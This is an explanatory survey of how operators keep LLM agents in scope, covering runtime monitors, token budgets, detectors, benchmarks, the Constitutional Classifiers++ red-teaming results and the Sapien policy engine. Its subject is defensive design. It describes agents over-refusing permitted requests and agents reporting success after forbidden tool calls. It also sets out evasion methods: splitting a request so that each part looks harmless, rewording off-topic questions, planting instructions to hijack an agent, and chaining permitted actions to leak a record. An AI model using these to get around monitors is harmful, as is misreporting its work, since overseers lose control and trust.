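The kind of counter affects whether anyone can analyse the rules in advance. Ray gives each day its own counter, which only rises. A program can determine whether a set of rules forbids anything if the rules are written in a restricted policy language built on such counters. Ray proves that no program can determine this for every set of rules if the language has two counters that can also fall and be tested for zero. An operator who wants a tool to find rules that never apply therefore has a reason to keep the policy language simple.

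### Holding and inserting actions

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay an action before allowing or blocking it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. An edit automaton can report to the program that an action has succeeded while holding it back, then release it once later actions make the whole sequence acceptable.

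Suppose the clinic requires an entry in its accounts after every refund. Ray uses a similar rule about payments and confirmations to show the limits of a gate that must allow or block each action immediately. If the gate allows the refund, the assistant may never make the entry, but if it blocks the refund, it may obstruct an assistant that was about to make the entry. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the assistant submits the entry, then release both.

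Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce infinite renewal properties, provided that software can decide whether each finite run is valid and that doing nothing is valid. Under such a property, an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. A valid run therefore keeps reaching points where everything so far is valid and the monitor can release any actions it has withheld. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

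A runtime check cannot enforce "every patient gets an answer" when patients' requests overlap. Ligatti and colleagues show this with a program that must eventually close every resource it opens. With two or more resources, the program can close each one and still always have another open. Similarly, a busy clinic can answer every patient without ever reaching a point where nobody is waiting.

The clinic can settle for a weaker guarantee by sending a prepared reply with its telephone number after two minutes. As long as the layer is running, every patient then gets a reply, though it may not answer the question.

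A monitor can hold an action only if the agent can continue without an outside response to it. It cannot hold an email if the agent's next step depends on the recipient's reply, or a refund if the next step needs the bank's receipt. *Kairos* (2026), which holds agents' effects and validates them before committing them, adds that the monitor must tell the agent when it refuses a held effect. Otherwise, the clinic's assistant might tell a patient that her refund is on its way when the monitor has refused it.

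Holding one action can also make it safer to block a later one. The assistant moves an appointment by cancelling the old slot and booking a new one. If the gate allows the cancellation but blocks the booking, the patient has no appointment, even though both verdicts may have been correct. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors guarantee safety for only one step or a few steps ahead. The clinic's gate could avoid this problem by holding the cancellation until the new booking has passed its check.

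### Costs that appear only afterwards

The refund check works because the request includes the amount. Many costs of running a model, however, are unknown in advance. Providers charge by the token (a short piece of text), and nobody knows how many tokens a reply will use until the model has written it.

Ye and Tan (2026) open *Agent Contracts* with the example of a system without a budget, in which two agents sent each other requests for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. To limit such costs, they propose a contract that specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, skills, resource budgets, time limit, success criteria and conditions for termination. The agent must not use more of any resource than its budget allows. If it delegates work, the budgets it hands out must not add up to more than its own.

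An external monitor adds up an agent's consumption after each action and halts the agent when the total reaches a limit. Ye and Tan acknowledge that the total is unknown during a model call, so the monitor can stop the next call but not the current one. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. None of the 50 trials broke the delegation rule, but that rule limits only how much budget agents receive, not how much they spend.

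In Basin and colleagues' terms, token use during a call is at best observable, but the start of the next call is controllable. An operator can reduce the overshoot by capping the length of each reply. Ye and Tan still class cost ceilings as only approximately enforceable, but they class limits on the number of calls as fully enforceable because the monitor can count a call before allowing it.

Even an imprecise budget can prevent a runaway loop. On 70 programming problems, agents under contract used 90% fewer tokens on average. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 60% for agents without a contract, but the difference was not statistically significant. Not all of the saving came from the budget, because the agents under contract also had at most three rounds of revision, while the others had six.

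### Before release, during streaming and after the fact

A check can prevent an effect only if it acts before what Khan calls the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself. An email reaches this point when it is handed over for delivery, and a reply on a patient's screen reaches it when the words appear.

| When the check acts | What it can judge | What it can still prevent if the effect is irreversible |
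|---|---|---|
| Before release | The complete output | The whole effect |
| During streaming | The text so far | Only the part not yet shown |
| After the fact | The output and its consequences | Only repetition and further harm |

Checking the whole reply before release offers the most protection, but the patient has to wait for the model to finish and the monitor to judge the reply. Many chat services instead stream their replies as the model produces them. A monitor may then cut off a reply about painkillers only after the dose has appeared. It could even make the reply more dangerous by cutting it off before "but no more than three times a day". An operator can reduce this risk by holding back each sentence until the monitor has judged it, although a sentence that is harmless alone may become dangerous when combined with the next. Tool calls don't have this problem if the software executes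 them only when they are complete.

A stop that comes too late can also look as if it worked. In Khan's tests, all six frameworks had cases where an action took effect after the software reported a cancellation or after a deadline passed. If the receptionist cancels a refund and the screen confirms it, she has no reason to check whether the money left the wallet anyway.

Checks after the fact are still useful when an effect is reversible. The clinic can restore a wrongly cancelled appointment if nobody has taken the slot. It can also move the commit point by collecting the day's refunds and paying them in the evening, which gives staff several hours to find a mistake before the money goes out. Patients would wait only a few hours longer for their refunds. Once a parent has read a dose, however, a later check can at most prompt the nurse to telephone her.

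## Judging whether text is in scope

Enforcing the clinic's topic rule requires judging what each reply means. Operators can choose among four kinds of detector, which differ mainly in the input they use.

### What each detector sees

The simplest detector is the assistant itself. The operator lists permitted and forbidden topics in the system prompt, and the assistant decides whether to answer or decline as it writes. Its input is the whole conversation, including any text that might override the operator's rules. The assistant gives no score, so the operator can make it stricter only by rewording the prompt.

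A separate classifier is a smaller model that developers train only to judge whether text is in scope. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes how to build one before an assistant has users. It defines a request as off-topic if it is irrelevant to the scope in the system prompt. A language model generates many system prompts, with on-topic and off-topic requests for each, and the classifier learns from these labelled pairs. The classifier never sees the assistant's reply, so it would miss one that answers a question about an appointment and then adds an unrequested drug dose.

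A second general-purpose model can act as a judge. It receives the written rules and the conversation, including the drafted reply, and returns a verdict. The operator can change what the judge enforces by editing the rules. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harm categories, such as Llama Guard, is much harder to adapt. However, each verdict from a judge requires another call to a large model.

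The fourth kind of detector reads the assistant's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest version is a linear probe, which calculates

p = σ(w·x + b).

Here, x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Probes are extremely cheap because the model has already computed x. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimate that probing every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. But only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so a clinic that rents a model would depend on the provider. (Representation rerouting, a training method, also works on internal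 states, but it changes the model instead of scoring it.)

### Thresholds and rare violations

Classifiers and probes usually return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the gate blocks a reply. Suppose the clinic's monitor scores three drafts for medical advice. The painkiller dose for a six-year-old gets 0.9, the fasting instructions attached to a blood test get 0.7, and advice to stop taking a blood thinner gets 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 blocks all three, so the patient having the blood test isn't told to fast. A threshold of 0.8 lets the fasting instructions through, but also the advice about the blood thinner. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. No threshold sorts all three drafts correctly, because the fasting instructions, which are permitted, score higher than the blood thinner advice, which is forbidden.

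Even a detector with low error rates raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Imagine a company that runs scheduling assistants for thousands of clinics. The assistants produce a million outputs a day, and 0.1% of these are out of scope. The company's monitor misses 5% of the out-of-scope outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the in-scope ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
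| Out of scope | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| In scope | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, about 9%, are correct. If a person needs 30 seconds to read each flagged output, the company has to pay for 91 hours of reading a day. If the gate blocks every flagged output, it withholds 9,990 in-scope replies to stop 950 out-of-scope ones.

In general, if q is the share of outputs that are out of scope, β is the miss rate and α is the false alarm rate, then

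share of flags that are right = q(1 − β) / [q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α].

If a tenth of the outputs were out of scope, 91% of the same monitor's flags would be right. If only 0.1% were, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.095% for even half of its flags to be right. Developers often test detectors on data in which violations are common, so a good test result may be a poor guide to how many flags will be right in service.

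A second check on the flagged outputs can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first monitor and its mistakes are independent, it confirms about 903 of the 950 real violations and only 100 of the 9,990 false alarms, so 90% of the remaining flags are right. But the two checks together miss about 98 violations, up from 50 with the first monitor alone. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because both checks could easily flag a harmless question that mentions painkillers.

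### Off-topic questions that look on-topic

Many operators rely on the system prompt alone to keep an agent in scope. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by building 21 purpose-specific agents, including a medical scheduler, on each of 20 open-weight models. Each agent's system prompt gave its role, its permitted and forbidden behaviour, and a standard reply for anything out of scope. In each of three languages, each agent received 50 on-topic questions, which it should answer, and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, which it should refuse. It then received the same exam questions, reworded by another model to look like part of the agent's job.

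The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of two rates:

score = 2AR / (A + R).

The score is the harmonic mean of A, the share of on-topic questions that the model accepts, and R, the average of its refusal rates on the plain and reworded off-topic questions. In English, Qwen-3 (235B) accepted 99.05% of on-topic questions and refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic ones, but only 28.70% of the reworded ones. This gives an R of 64.01 and a score of 77.8. A harmonic mean lies closer to the lower value, and a model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero.

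These are some of the English results. The last four rows are commercial models, which Lei and colleagues tested in addition to the 20 open-weight ones.

| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 78 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73 |
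| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60 |

The results for individual models are more informative than the averages. The paper's introduction gives an average miss rate of 12% for plain off-topic questions, but that figure matches the average for just three of the larger models. Llama-3.1 (8B) missed 75%. Models with similar scores can also fail in different ways that matter to an operator. Mistral and Qwen-3 score about the same, but Mistral turned away more than a quarter of legitimate questions, while Qwen-3 answered most of the disguised off-topic ones.

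The column for plain questions is probably closer to ordinary use, because a clinic's patients have little reason to disguise an exam question as a question about appointments. The column for reworded questions shows how the models perform when someone does try to disguise one. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that cannot detect an obviously out-of-scope question cannot be trusted with a complicated policy either. This seems plausible for the weaker models, but they did not test complicated policies.

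Answering one off-topic question can also make an agent more likely to answer others. In a further experiment, Lei and colleagues started with a reworded off-topic question that a human-resources agent was likely to answer, then continued the conversation. On Llama-3.3 (70B), the agent's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for reworded ones. Gemma-3 (27B) still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusal rate for reworded ones fell from 74.2% to 23.3%. Ending the conversation after the first breach would prevent this, but something outside the model has to detect the breach.

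Lei and colleagues also added a reminder after each question that told the model to return to its system prompt. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 85.4% of reworded questions instead of 4.2% and still accepted 98.3% of on-topic ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reminder raised refusals of reworded questions from 37.3% to 93.8% but lowered acceptance of on-topic questions from 96.7% to 56.6%. An operator would have to test the reminder on its own model before relying on it.

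These figures are all from 2025. The best commercial models already did well then, but Lei and colleagues found another rewording that led ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer off-topic questions. More capable models may not all improve equally. In 2026, *ScopeBench* tested agents' actions and found significant differences in scope adherence between models with extremely similar capability scores.

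### Judging against written rules

More recent tests look at models as judges of somebody else's text. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, built 318 customer-service conversations for airlines, health care and insurance. They simulated an agent and secretly replaced some of its guidelines with wrong ones, so they knew which turns broke which rule. Each judge then had to name the guideline that governed each of the agent's turns and say whether the turn violated it. The health care results include these:

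| Judge | Violations caught | Compliant turns judged correctly | Whole conversations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.8% | 92.4% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 87.3% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 92.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 87.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 49.3% | 1.8% |

Among the large commercial judges shown, miss rates in health care ranged from about 5% for Gemini 3 Pro to 22% for GPT-5. False alarm rates are harder to determine because a judge was also marked wrong on a compliant turn if it named the wrong guideline, an error that wouldn't cause a gate to block the reply. The figures for whole conversations are low partly because conversations average about 17 turns, and a single mistake makes the whole conversation count as wrong.

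The test is harder than ordinary service in one respect. Yang and colleagues kept a violation only if another model had failed to detect it, so clumsier violations would probably be easier to catch. But operators should still expect the kinds of errors found in the test. When Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes, they found that it was too strict with compliant turns and too lenient with violations. It rejected paraphrases that the guideline allowed, yet it accepted an agent that kept talking when it should have transferred the customer to a person. The most common mistake was matching a turn to the wrong guideline, which accounted for 70% of the missed violations they reviewed.

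Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,400 examples from the airline domain only, and it beat GPT-5 at catching violations in all three domains. A clinic could therefore get a better judge by training a small model on a modest amount of well-chosen data than by using some much larger models, although in this study the training and test data came from the same generator.

Rules that depend on one another make the task harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 frontier models and 5 specialised guard models on 1,000 conversations, each with policies of about twenty rules. Each model had to return the exact set of rules that the conversation violated. The test had three levels. At the first, each rule stood alone. The second added exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. The third expressed the policy in invented concepts, so that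 models could not rely on what they had learned about safety in training. GPT-5.5 did best, but found the exact set in only 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels.

Those figures are not miss rates for a gate, because a gate only has to detect whether a reply broke at least one rule. A judge that finds three of four violations would still block the reply. The drop between the first two levels is more relevant, because real scopes contain exceptions, such as the clinic's permission to repeat fasting instructions despite its ban on medical advice. The clinic should test the two rules together, because a judge may apply each correctly alone and still get the combination wrong.

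The automatic judge also needs to be checked. Yang and colleagues used models to write the conversations and to confirm that the simulated agent had followed its altered guidelines. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which evaluates chatbots against combinations of an organisation's policies, does not claim that its automatic judge has the same error rates as people. To measure a monitor's miss rate, an operator still needs people to label a sample of the operator's own conversations.

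### Learning only from in-scope examples

A new clinic may have plenty of questions about appointments but few examples of everything else that patients might ask. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, a paper from May 2026, proposes a gate that learns from in-scope examples alone. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's activations into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as financial results. The gate works as follows:

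1. As the model reads a request, the gate records the activations at each of its layers.
2. The sparse autoencoder translates each layer's activations into features. The gate averages them over the request, discards features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest.
3. During training, the gate counts how often feature i at one layer occurs together with feature j at the next. From these counts it estimates p(j | i), the probability of finding j after i in an in-scope request.
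4. For a new request, the gate averages −log p(j | i) over the pairs of active features and then over the layers. A high average means that the request took an unfamiliar path through the model, so the gate rejects it.

The researchers tested the gate on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They compared it with a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether a text is more probable under a model fine-tuned on in-scope examples than under the original model. One measure was the share of in-scope texts that a method rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of out-of-scope texts.

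The older method, the likelihood-ratio test, was clearly better when the out-of-scope texts were on subjects far from the scope. With online forum posts in scope and the smaller model, it wrongly rejected less than 1% of in-scope texts, while the gate rejected between 3% and 62%, depending on the out-of-scope texts. The gate did better when the in-scope and out-of-scope texts resembled each other. On news stories, with one of four subjects in scope at a time, the gate wrongly rejected between 3% and 51% of in-scope texts, while the likelihood-ratio test rejected between 67% and 80%.

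Some of the gate's mistakes on the news stories are understandable. After training on business news, it accepted a story about a computer maker's quarterly loss, which was labeled science and technology in the dataset. A human editor might have put it in either section. The clinic would face the same difficulty with a question about painkillers before an operation.

The gate failed on CLINC150, a collection of requests to assistants that covers 150 specific intents, from banking queries to mechanical instructions. With the smaller model, it had to reject 83% of in-scope requests to catch 95% of the out-of-scope ones. The larger model reduced this to 48%. The researchers attribute the failure to coarse features, since many different intents activate the same ones and leave no distinct path to learn. A larger set of features might help, but they did not test one.

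This failure matters more to the clinic than the success on news stories, because questions about what to bring to an appointment and what to take before one may activate much the same features. Even the gate's best false alarm rate, about 3%, is three times the rate in the company's example, where nine flags in ten were wrong. The paper recommends using the gate as one part of a larger defence and suggests setting its threshold on representative in-scope traffic. It also warns that false rejections may affect some groups of users more than others. For example, a patient who writes in Frisian could be refused far more often than one who writes in English if the traffic used to set the threshold included no Frisian.

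### Requests that only look out of scope

A system over-refuses when it rejects requests it should have served. Suppose a patient asks an assistant to move Tuesday's appointment because her new painkillers make her too drowsy to drive. A check on her request may block it for mentioning painkillers, even though the assistant would only have offered her another slot.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that judging the request alone is the main cause of over-refusal in safety checks for models that handle both images and text. Such a check has to assume that a risky request will produce a harmful response, but models often respond with a refusal or a warning, which doesn't need to be blocked. Li and Zhan therefore trained classifiers on the model's hidden states to predict whether the coming output would be harmful. In the training data, they treated a harmful request followed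 by a refusal as safe. They report that their method caught about as much harmful content as existing checks and refused far fewer harmless requests.

These classifiers detect harm, so a clinic would have to train its own on out-of-scope replies. Judging the reply, and not only the question, would also suit the clinic well. If a parent asks about a dose and the assistant replies with the nurse's telephone number, the reply is in scope even though the question was not.

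Operators can check for over-refusal with matched cases. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests tool-using agents on groups of four tasks that share tools and a workflow but differ in the facts that make an action authorised or forbidden. One version keeps the alarming wording but supplies the missing permission. If an agent completes some of the other versions but refuses this one, the problem is probably its judgement about the boundary rather than a lack of skill. The clinic could write similar pairs for its monitor, such as the same question about eating before a blood test with and without instructions attached to the booking.

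### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system combines several of these detectors and has the most detailed published results from real traffic among the systems discussed here. It looks for content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is a narrower task than judging whether text is in scope. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, which had one classifier for requests and another for replies. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about harmful and permissible content.

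The newer system works in two stages. A linear probe on the model's activations watches every conversation while the model is writing. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examines both the request and the reply. The system then combines the two raw scores, z, before they become probabilities:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

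The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only requires some extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment that did not affect users' conversations. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Combining the stages also helps because their errors are partly independent. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

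The paper reports that the new system adds 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation did, which is easily mistaken for 3.5% of the compute used to run the model. Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the new system adds about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their own versions of the systems, the drop was smaller, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, so it does not show how many refusals were mistakes.

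To look for misses, Anthropic paid people to attack the system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. One attack, found after 30 hours, worked on more than five of the questions, and none worked on all eight. The previous generation had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts, so the improvement over it looks real. An intermediate version had 2 failures in 226,000 attempts, which is too close to the final system's result to show which of the two is better. Anthropic, which developed the system, also designed and ran these tests.

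Much of the design is meant to counter deliberate evasion. Testers got past the first generation by disguising a request or its answer so that each looked harmless on its own. A classifier that reads both together is harder to fool. The disguises also made the model less useful to an attacker. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues still expect attackers to find disguises that harm the answers less.

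These low error rates might not carry over to a clinic. Very few ordinary conversations involve anything close to weapons, but patients often mention medicines to a scheduling assistant. Because the method starts from written rules, a developer could write rules about appointments and train classifiers on them, though the paper reports no test of this. The clinic would have to measure how many of its patients' ordinary questions such a classifier blocks.

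Paid testers' failure to find a fully successful attack also doesn't prove that a system is secure. Testers of an earlier two-stage version found no attack that drew fully detailed answers to every target question. But experts outside the bounty programme found attacks that worked across most of the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

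## Checking actions before they run

A tool call is easier to check than a reply because it has a fixed form. A call such as refund(booking 4417, 35 euros) has a tool name, a target and an amount that must be a number. A program can check each part against a rule without interpreting its meaning. A reply such as "we'll sort out your fee" might or might not promise a refund.

How much easier it is to check a tool call than a reply depends on the tool. *Sapien* contrasts a payment tool, whose arguments show what a call will do, with a tool that runs any Python program it receives. To judge a call to the second tool, a checker would have to work out what the program does. Free text inside a call, such as the body of an email, still needs the fallible detectors used for replies.

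### A policy engine's cycle

Suppose the clinic lets its receptionist approve refunds between 50 and 100 euros. A patient who cancelled a long appointment in time asks for her 80 euros back, and the assistant has already refunded 300 euros that day. Approval and logging in this example follow the design Muruaga (2026) proposes in *Bounded Agents*.

1. **Intercept.** The assistant writes the call, and a gateway outside the model holds it.
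2. **Look up identity and state.** The engine reads from a signed session record which assistant is acting and for whom. It then fetches the booking, the day's total and the list of earlier calls.
3. **Evaluate the rules.** The patient paid, cancelled in time and has had no refund. The new total would be 380 euros, which is below 500. But 80 euros is above the assistant's own limit, so the verdict is "ask".
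4. **Ask.** The receptionist approves. Her approval is a token that works once and contains a hash of the action, the booking and the amount. If the assistant changes the amount to 90 euros, the hash no longer matches and the engine denies the call.
5. **Log, then pay.** The engine records the verdict before the wallet pays. If it cannot reach the log, it denies the call.

If the clinic had already refunded the booking, the third step would have returned "deny" without involving the receptionist.

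Each log entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. Someone could still delete the most recent entries without leaving a break. Muruaga's remedy is to publish the latest hash elsewhere at regular intervals.

Instead of fixed amounts, an operator can decide when to ask by scoring each action's impact:

I = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × possible damage + w₃ × data sensitivity.

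Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the engine asks for approval if the impact I exceeds a threshold. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a refund that scores 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 has an impact of 0.42. Moving an appointment might score 0.1 on all three factors, for an impact of 0.1. A threshold of 0.4 would send only the refund to the receptionist. Zabolotnii found that weighted sums can hide a serious problem among harmless signals, but here the sum only determines whether to ask for approval, and the call must still pass every other condition separately.

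### Keeping track of earlier calls

Ordinary access control ignores what an agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. The advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only an engine that follows both can detect that information may have passed between the two sides. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but they have seen agents take thousands of steps on a task. An engine would therefore do better to keep a running summary than to reread the whole history before each call.

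The summary must contain everything the rules refer to. If the rules only forbid combinations of actions, an ordered list of the kinds of action taken so far is enough. If a rule requires the refund to equal the fee the patient paid, the summary must also include the fee.

*Sapien*, a system from Google, stores both an agent's progress and the data it has seen. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy for the task. Its only inputs are the user's request and the tools' documentation, so instructions that an attacker plants in an email or web page cannot reach it. The policy is a pattern of permitted tool calls. It can require one call before another, offer a choice between calls, allow repetition or let two subtasks proceed in any order.

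Sapien then compiles the pattern into a nondeterministic finite automaton, a state machine that can follow several possibilities at once. It needs to do so because a call may belong to more than one subtask. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant to refund the appointment she cancelled and to move the one she still has. The policy might be:

Two sequences of actions can run in any order relative to each other. One looks up x, then refunds x if the patient cancelled it. The other looks up y, then moves y if it is still active.

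The patient cancelled Tuesday's appointment and still has Friday's. The engine tracks the task like this:

| Call | Verdict | Possibilities the engine keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Tuesday | Allow | x = Tuesday, or y = Tuesday |
| Look up Friday | Allow | x = Tuesday and y = Friday, or the reverse |
| Refund Friday | Deny | Unchanged |
| Refund Tuesday | Allow | x = Tuesday and y = Friday |
| Move Friday | Allow | Both subtasks finished |

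The engine denies the refund for Friday because x is not a cancelled Friday appointment under either possibility. After it allows the refund for Tuesday, it discards the possibility that x was Friday.

Some tasks cannot have a full policy in advance. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on her online to-do list, Sapien's first policy permits only fetching the list. It also contains a hole, which Sapien fills with a new policy once the agent has read the list. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence what the agent may do, but the user accepted that when she delegated the task.

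Sapien takes the user's request as given and does not check whether she is entitled to what she asks for. This suits a personal assistant, but a patient at the clinic could ask for a refund she isn't owed, so the clinic would also need its own limits.

### Sapien against a hijacked agent

The usual way to test such a system is to plant malicious instructions and count how often the agent obeys, so the result depends partly on how well the model resists. Sapien's developers instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and that every AI judge consulted by a policy was fooled. They then asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They looked for such sequences by replaying known attacks, having another model search for new ones and settling the remaining cases by hand.

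The researchers used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in settings such as banking and travel. The researchers combined these tasks with attackers' goals to make 949 attacks. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and over 600 tools. It came without attacks, so they wrote 212 that misuse the tools each task needs. The baseline was an allow-list, which permits certain tools for the whole task, whatever their arguments. The four models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

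| Test | Attacks ruled out by allow-list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon subset, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The Toolathlon results are more informative about stateful rules than the AgentDojo results, because many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so even a simple list of allowed tools stops them. When an attack misuses a tool that the task requires, the engine has to check the arguments and the earlier calls. In those cases, Sapien ruled out about twice as many attacks as the list, but more than a third still got through in the full test.

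Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the policies in place. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On the Toolathlon subset, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Most failures came from policies based on wrong guesses about data the policy writer had not seen. For example, one policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

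An agent can often recover from a blocked action if there is another way to do the task. On the full Toolathlon suite, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, blocks were rare but usually stopped the one action that would complete the task, and 11 of the 20 runs with a block failed.

Writing the policy takes far longer than applying it. Applying fixed rules took less than a millisecond per step, but the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, compared with 548 seconds without a policy. A clinic whose assistant does the same few tasks every day could avoid much of this delay by writing most of its rules once.

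### When blocking calls raises task success

Ray's gate reduced attacks but also made the agent finish fewer tasks. A gate can instead help an agent finish more tasks if the calls it blocks would have ruined them anyway. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More* on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the airline's policy forbids. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error and report success. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

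The researchers added four gates, each a short program that read the database before a call could change it. The gates checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the agent was changing the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before writing to it. If a gate rejected a call, the agent received the reason and could try something else.

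The gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% with five attempts at each task. A repeat with fifteen new attempts per task gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates also made the agent more consistent: it would succeed on all five attempts at 26% of tasks, compared with 8% without them. The more capable gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

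Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action. On these, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The effect was clearest in a task where a customer lied to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16, because the cancellation gate used the booking record instead of the customer's claims.

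An audit compared each call the gates blocked with the benchmark's correct solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were right, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the improvement. This seems to overstate the evidence, because removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by only 2 percentage points. Removing any one of the other four raised it.

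The gates did not help where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 of 64, partly because a bug in a gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, BFCL, the gate never fired in 200 tests. Blocking a bad call does not give the agent a good plan, and on one airline task the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five times.

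Some of the gain may come from the explanation the agent gets with each rejection of which rule it broke. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether emphasizing the same rules more in the prompt would have worked as well. They also wrote the gates for the same tasks they tested them on. If a gate crashes, the action runs unchecked.

### Safe permissions that are unsafe together

An agent can leak a record by combining a permitted read with a permitted email. To prevent this, Muruaga proposes a list of forbidden combinations. Once the agent has used one half of a forbidden pair, the engine denies the other half for the rest of the session. A rule covering more than two actions applies only if they occur in the listed order. For example, an agent could get around a ban on reading a record and then emailing outside by reading the record, copying it into a shared file and sending that file to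 a colleague. A rule against that three-step sequence would catch this.

The engine also restricts what an agent can hand on to another. If each scope consists of permitted resources R, permitted actions A, permitted classes of data D and forbidden combinations X, the second agent receives

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

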